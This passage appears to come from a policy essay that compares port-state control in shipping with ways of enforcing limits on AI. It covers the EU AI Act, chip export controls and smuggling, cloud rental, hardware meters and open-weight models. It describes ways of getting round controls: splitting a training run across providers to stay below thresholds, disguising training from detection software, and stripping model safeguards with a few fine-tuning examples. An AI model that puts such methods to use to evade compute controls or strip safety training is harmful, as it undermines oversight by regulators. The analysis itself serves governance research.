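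MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty lets members act against any country that tries to build superintelligence, whether or not that country has joined. Except in emergencies, Article XII requires them to try other measures first, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved.

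MIRI's proposed agreement goes far beyond Article V(7) of the Maritime Labour Convention. A ship from a country outside the convention can enter a member's port if it meets the standards, but a country outside MIRI's agreement could not buy the chips, whatever it promised about their use. MIRI's reason is that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Exclusion might still not be enough. The shadow fleet's owners gave up ordinary trade for a more profitable one, and a government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage might accept much larger losses.

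A country that refuses to sell chips is using power over its own trade, as it does when it closes a port. A strike on a foreign data centre needs a different legal basis, and a treaty cannot remove the rights of a country that never signed it. MIRI cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent, but that chapter mainly covers action by the Security Council, whereas under the draft, members could act on their own evidence, subject to review by the agreement's council.

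No government has adopted the draft, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) wrote that the political will for it did not exist. The draft does cover the departure of a key member, an event that could undo Trager's scheme. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the council could use that time to make sure the country does not keep the means to build superintelligence. But the council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide unanimously, so either could presumably block measures against itself.

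## Whether AI has anything like a port

When an inspector boards a ship in Rotterdam, most of what the labour convention regulates is on board, because the ship that came to unload is also the workplace.

An AI product can be used in one country while the computers that trained it and run it are in another. If an official in Rotterdam opens a chatbot on a laptop, the model may be running in Texas, and its developer may have trained it a year earlier in another data centre. The official can question the model but will learn little from its answers about how much computing power went into it or which safety tests the developer skipped. The official also can't tell from a foreign firm's exports that the firm lets a model decide whom to dismiss.

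Port inspectors face a milder form of this problem. They cannot see how long a sailor slept in mid-ocean, so they rely on records, which some masters falsify. On a ship, hours of rest and some of the pay are hidden from inspectors in this way, whereas with AI nearly everything that happens before the sale is hidden.

A government that wants to enforce a limit on AI therefore needs another point that companies have to pass. The main candidates are the sale of the product, the supply of chips, the rental of computing power and checks built into the hardware.

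### Selling into Europe

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a port rule. Under Article 2, it applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also applies to foreign providers and users of an AI system whose output is for use in the EU.

Suppose a German bank sends loan applications to a contractor in a country without AI rules. The contractor scores them with a system that nobody sells in Europe and sends back the results. The EU AI Act applies to the contractor because the scores are intended for use in Germany, even though the system stays abroad. On paper this reaches further than port control, but a list of scores does not show what produced it, and German officials would probably have to start with the bank, whose records they can demand. The rule is much weaker if no local firm is involved.

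The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If a model falls short, the EU's AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Withdrawal resembles a ban more than a detention, since the developer can still earn money from the model everywhere else.

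These powers of enforcement, including fines, took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models began, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An amending regulation of 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, to December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products will follow in August 2028. The bank's contractor has just under a year before most of its duties begin. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendments mainly delayed its requirements.

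Inspectors also lack agreed standards. A company that meets the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act, much as a ship's labour certificate counts as initial evidence that the ship complies with the Convention. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It refers developers to a code of practice, which does not give them the same presumption.

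*Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate, discussed enforcement priorities and recent incidents on 17 September. The AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to tell whether it would withdraw a leading American model.

Some companies have avoided European rules by withholding products from Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld models that handle images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple delayed its iPhone AI features, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital markets. Apple released them there the following year. Neither case was mainly about the AI Act, but both suggest that large companies would rather stay out for a while than ignore EU law. Keeping a dangerous product out of Europe protects Europeans from it but does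 very little to stop anyone from building it.

A shipowner who improves a ship's cabins to pass inspection in Rotterdam also has better cabins when the ship docks in Houston. AI companies may not have to extend their improvements to other markets. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that a company can sell one model everywhere and prepare the risk assessments only for its European customers. This costs little because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. They also cite Iradukunda's reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would cost more than one safe version for all.

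Whether a European rule affects AI use elsewhere probably depends on the duty it imposes. A company can limit paperwork to Europe. But if a developer trains a model to refuse to help with weapons, that training applies wherever the model is used. Filters around the model are an intermediate case, because a company can keep them on everywhere or switch them off country by country.

### Chips cross the border once

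AI chips are physical goods, and few companies can make the best ones. In October 2022 and October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the controls use performance thresholds and also cover chipmaking equipment, including the most advanced machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

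The controls work only if someone checks who uses the chips after the sale, notices when a buyer in another country passes them on, and stops restricted companies from renting the same computing power elsewhere. Ansari points out that the controls themselves don't provide the means to do any of this.

By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a smuggling network that used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, according to Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 5,000 of them working together could train a model past the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which European law treats it as a systemic risk, in about two months.

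On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The chips usually leave Nvidia inside other companies' computers, and Huang said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer".

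The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that senators asked mostly about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia tried to check the shipments, but data centres often kept the computers boxed for weeks or months before setting them up, and at some point Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put the company on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Both Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

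In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Nvidia has developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but Huang conceded that no company can stop smuggling alone. The denial serves Nvidia's interests, so it is less credible than the concession, which hurts them. Even if both are true, Nvidia lost track of its chips after a few resales.

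A bulk carrier might make 20 port calls a year, so an owner whose ship passes one inspection still has to think about the next. An AI chip crosses the border once and can then be used for years. The seller can refuse further sales, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, but cannot take back the chips the customer already has.

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would add checks after export by requiring a mechanism for verifying where chips are. This could be inspections of the data centre, statements by the company or a signal from the chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite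 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the claim.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. A server in Singapore, for example, sends a question that only that chip can answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means a round trip of at most 1,000 km. The chip is therefore within 500 km of the server, which rules out China. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is elsewhere, because network congestion also causes delays, but it would give an inspector a reason to visit.

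Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill refers to "periodic" inspections, so a company might know when to expect one and move things out of sight. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because boxes in a warehouse, unlike a ship's cabins, are easy to move before an inspection. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

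American chip controls also have a different purpose from port control. A port admits a ship once the owner has fixed it, which gives the owner a reason to fix it. The US controls keep restricted chips from Chinese companies no matter how carefully those companies test their models, so the controls give nobody a reason to adopt a safety limit. Governments could instead allow chip sales to any data centre that accepts inspection.

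### Renting what a company cannot buy

A company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on them over the internet. For years, Chinese companies could legally do this if the chips were outside China. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS was mapping in August 2026 how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers reportedly did this (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

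American politicians had been trying to close this gap. The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). By November a stricter bill on remote access had passed the House, and Chinese companies were rushing to secure computing power abroad before access was restricted, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). On 16 November BIS issued its own rule. Its stated purpose is to stop restricted users from getting round the controls by renting capacity in overseas data centres (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). The rule is less than three weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

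One advantage of enforcing limits through chip rental rather than chip sales is that the customer keeps coming back. A cloud company can cut off a training run partway through, which is closer to detaining a ship than refusing to sell more chips is. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud companies duties similar to those of banks. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify their identities and the kind of work they run, and refuse service to those that break the rules.

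Cloud companies already record, for billing, how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much network traffic it generates. From these records they can probably tell whether the customer is training a large model and estimate how much computation it uses. They cannot tell what data the customer trains on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing its code and data. Without that access, they could enforce a limit on the size of training runs but not a duty to train safely.

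A customer can also divide the work among several companies. At the chip speed assumed above, training with 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,900 chips running for 100 days. If the customer rents a quarter of them from each of four companies, each company sees about 720 chips and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. Only someone who combined the four sets of records would notice the full training run. Splitting a run between distant data centres slows it down, but engineers are getting better at it.

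Customers refused in one country can also try another, and Heim and colleagues warn that the work will move unless many countries adopt their scheme. The United States had its own version in a 2023 presidential order, which called on cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

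Some leading AI developers have their own data centres or exclusive arrangements with a cloud company. In those cases, the company that keeps the records has a stake in the model those records are about. Liberia had a similar conflict of interest when it inspected ships whose owners paid its registration fees.

### Checks built into the hardware

Governments need measurements if they cannot rely on the companies' own figures. Ansari finds that Europe, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check how much computation a developer used. The article examines 20 possible hardware mechanisms and rates how close each is to working. The table covers five mechanisms for monitoring.

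| Check | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | How many chip-hours a customer uses | Usable now | Misses private data centres and customers who split their work |
| Software that recognises AI training | Whether a job is training a model | Usable now with cooperative customers | Nobody has tested it systematically against disguised work |
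| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term | A customer can go to another company |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large facility is running | Usable now for rough detection | Climate simulations and other heavy computing look similar |
| Meters on the chip | How many operations the chip performs | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Recognition software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the test used ordinary workloads. A developer with something to hide would try to disguise its training as something else, just as a dishonest shipowner keeps a second set of wage accounts.

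Meters on the chip would be harder to fool. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. Every circuit holds an allowance that falls as the chip works, and when the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence to continue. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case around the chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. This is easier to protect, but the whole system fails if someone breaks into that one processor. Existing chips count their operations, but engineers added the counters for debugging, and an owner with access to the chip's control software could interfere with them.

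The checks that an international treaty would most need are therefore the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work had started when the article appeared in April 2026, enough would be in use between late 2031 and 2034, and chips sold in the meantime would have no meters. The computation used in the largest training runs has been doubling about every six months, and at that rate it would be about 2,000 times greater by late 2031.

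Ansari argues that a meter can be breakable as long as an inspector can see that someone has broken it. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way. This standard is sensible because a government with a good laboratory can probably defeat any chip. But a seal is useful only if the country lets inspectors into the building.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A person can copy the files, disconnect from the internet and use the model on a private computer. The user does not buy or rent the model, and after the download no company can withdraw it or see what the user does with it. Governments can act against the developer before release, or against websites that host the files. Once a copy has been downloaded, there is nothing like a port where a state could inspect it.

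Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, long safety reviews of closed models lose much of their value. If a regulator keeps a new closed model off the market for six months of testing, an open-weight model of similar ability may have been in circulation for three months by the time the testing ends.

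The main argument for restricting open-weight models is that users can remove the safeguards and nobody can undo the release. According to research by Britain's AI Security Institute that Gomes cites, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough to remove them. The most capable models are hard to run without expensive chips, but smaller versions run on ordinary computers.

Gomes opposes restrictions that offer users no supervised alternative. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Elsewhere, governments and companies that want AI under their own control often have to download a model that someone else trained. If rich countries restrict such models, demand may move to unsupervised providers. Huang told the Senate that open models also help researchers examine and improve AI, although his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that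 run them.

Gomes also notes that researchers removed the safeguards of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten training examples for less than $0.20. This weakens the case for treating closed models as safe, but their risks still differ from those of downloadable models. The researchers used OpenAI's own service for customising models, so OpenAI could inspect such requests, close an account or repair the weakness, while the developer of a downloaded model can do none of these.

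The evidence that restrictions on model weights would drive users underground is indirect, since Gomes relies on chip smuggling and on a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used prohibited public AI tools. Still, a restriction in one country would do little about weights that a Chinese company publishes from China, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Only the government of the country where a developer trains a model can stop its release, so Chinese policy now matters more here than European law.

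The EU applies its rules to open-weight models, and the largest ones are not exempt from the duties on systemic risk. But it regulates developers mainly by the scale of their training. Removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computation, so whoever does it usually falls below every threshold.

### Small flag states and large AI powers

Flags of convenience belong mostly to small states. Liberia cannot do much to Germany if German inspectors detain a Liberian-flagged ship, so European ports could set conditions without fearing retaliation from flag states.

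The most capable AI models come mostly from the United States and China. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance and China has about 15%, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Gomes reproduces. A developer in either country that loses access to Europe still has a very large home market, while a shipowner who lost access to Europe would have had to rebuild the business.

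The United States can also retaliate. If the AI Office withdrew an American model, Washington could respond with tariffs or restrict the chips that European data centres need. The supply of chips is the strongest of the candidate ports, but the US government largely controls it, and a worldwide limit would have to restrain American developers. The government can use that control against China, but there is no reason to expect it to do the same to its own developers.

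In the United States, a 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and protects employees who report dangers. However, Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Anton Leicht that the federal government treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. He concludes that other countries cannot bind it and should concentrate on how AI is used within their own borders.

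Some smaller economies also control part of the chip supply. Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle refuse to supply anyone who breaks a limit, but neither is likely to try this against the United States, because Taiwan depends on American military support and ASML's machines contain American parts.

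### What middle-sized markets could enforce together

Schwab and colleagues surveyed the EU and 19 countries that have no leading AI developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI that covered assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions, but only 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none. Outside the EU, none of them legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

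Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds, as if eleven ports had inspectors but only one could detain ships. The other bodies can report a dangerous model but depend on someone else to act.

Jurisdictions also differ on which models carry extra duties. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has extra duties in the EU but not the corresponding ones in South Korea.

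The count of binding laws understates what some governments can do, because it covers what the texts require and not how companies respond. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read ministry guidance as "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. The survey also leaves out military and national security rules.

These countries could follow the Paris MoU, whose members agreed to use powers that each already had. Governments buy a great deal of software and financial regulators supervise banks, so a group of countries could require the same evaluation report for any model that a tax office, hospital or bank uses. A developer would prepare the report once and could sell in all of those countries. Japan already asks suppliers for this kind of evidence under its 2026 guideline. Countries without enforcement powers could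 pass their findings and incident reports to the AI Office, which can act on them, although this would give Brussels most of the influence.

How much a group can demand depends on what its market is worth to a developer. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year in the EU and another $10 billion in the other surveyed countries.

| What the rule would cost the company each year | EU acts alone | All act together |
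|---|---|---|
| $200 million for tests and reports | Comply | Comply |
| $15 billion in lost advantage from a smaller model | Leave | Comply |
| $50 billion from giving up its most advanced training | Leave | Leave |

By acting together, the markets in this example roughly double the pressure on the developer and prevent it from playing one off against another. But they cannot make a company give up something worth more than all of them combined. Port control could secure decent food for crews largely because the food costs very little compared with the value of access to Europe. A common set of AI tests seems achievable for the same reason, but a halt to the largest training runs does not, at least without the United States and China.

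### The conditions compared

Internal use is the hardest case. A developer might gain most from a model it never sells, for example by using it to design the next one. According to the preamble to the AI Act, the Act's duties do not cover a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A government can question firms on its own territory about such use, but a foreign firm that sells nothing there has no market access to lose.

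For cases where the enforcing country is not the developer's own, the table shows how well training, sale and internal use meet the main conditions that made port control work.

| Condition in shipping | AI training | AI sale | Internal use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship must come to a place the port state controls | Only if the developer needs its chips or data centres | Yes for paid services, no for downloaded models | No, unless the firm also operates there |
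| Inspectors can see much of the conduct | They may be able to estimate computation, but see little of the safety work | They can test the product, though tests may miss dangers | Almost never |
| Ships keep coming back | Yes for rented computing, no for chips already sold | Yes for online services | No |
| Inspectors have a common standard and documents to check | No, thresholds differ | Partly, in the EU | No |
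| Officials can stop the ship until the owner fixes the fault | Only through a chip or cloud supplier | Yes in the EU, rarely elsewhere | No |
| Avoiding the port costs more than complying | Doubtful for the most valuable models | Usually, if the rule is cheap and the market large | No |
| Neighbouring ports enforce together | No | Not yet | No |
| Crews and unions can report breaches | Partly, where the law protects staff who speak out | Yes, customers and outside testers can complain | Partly, where the law protects staff who speak out |
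| Most flag states have little power to retaliate | No | No | No |
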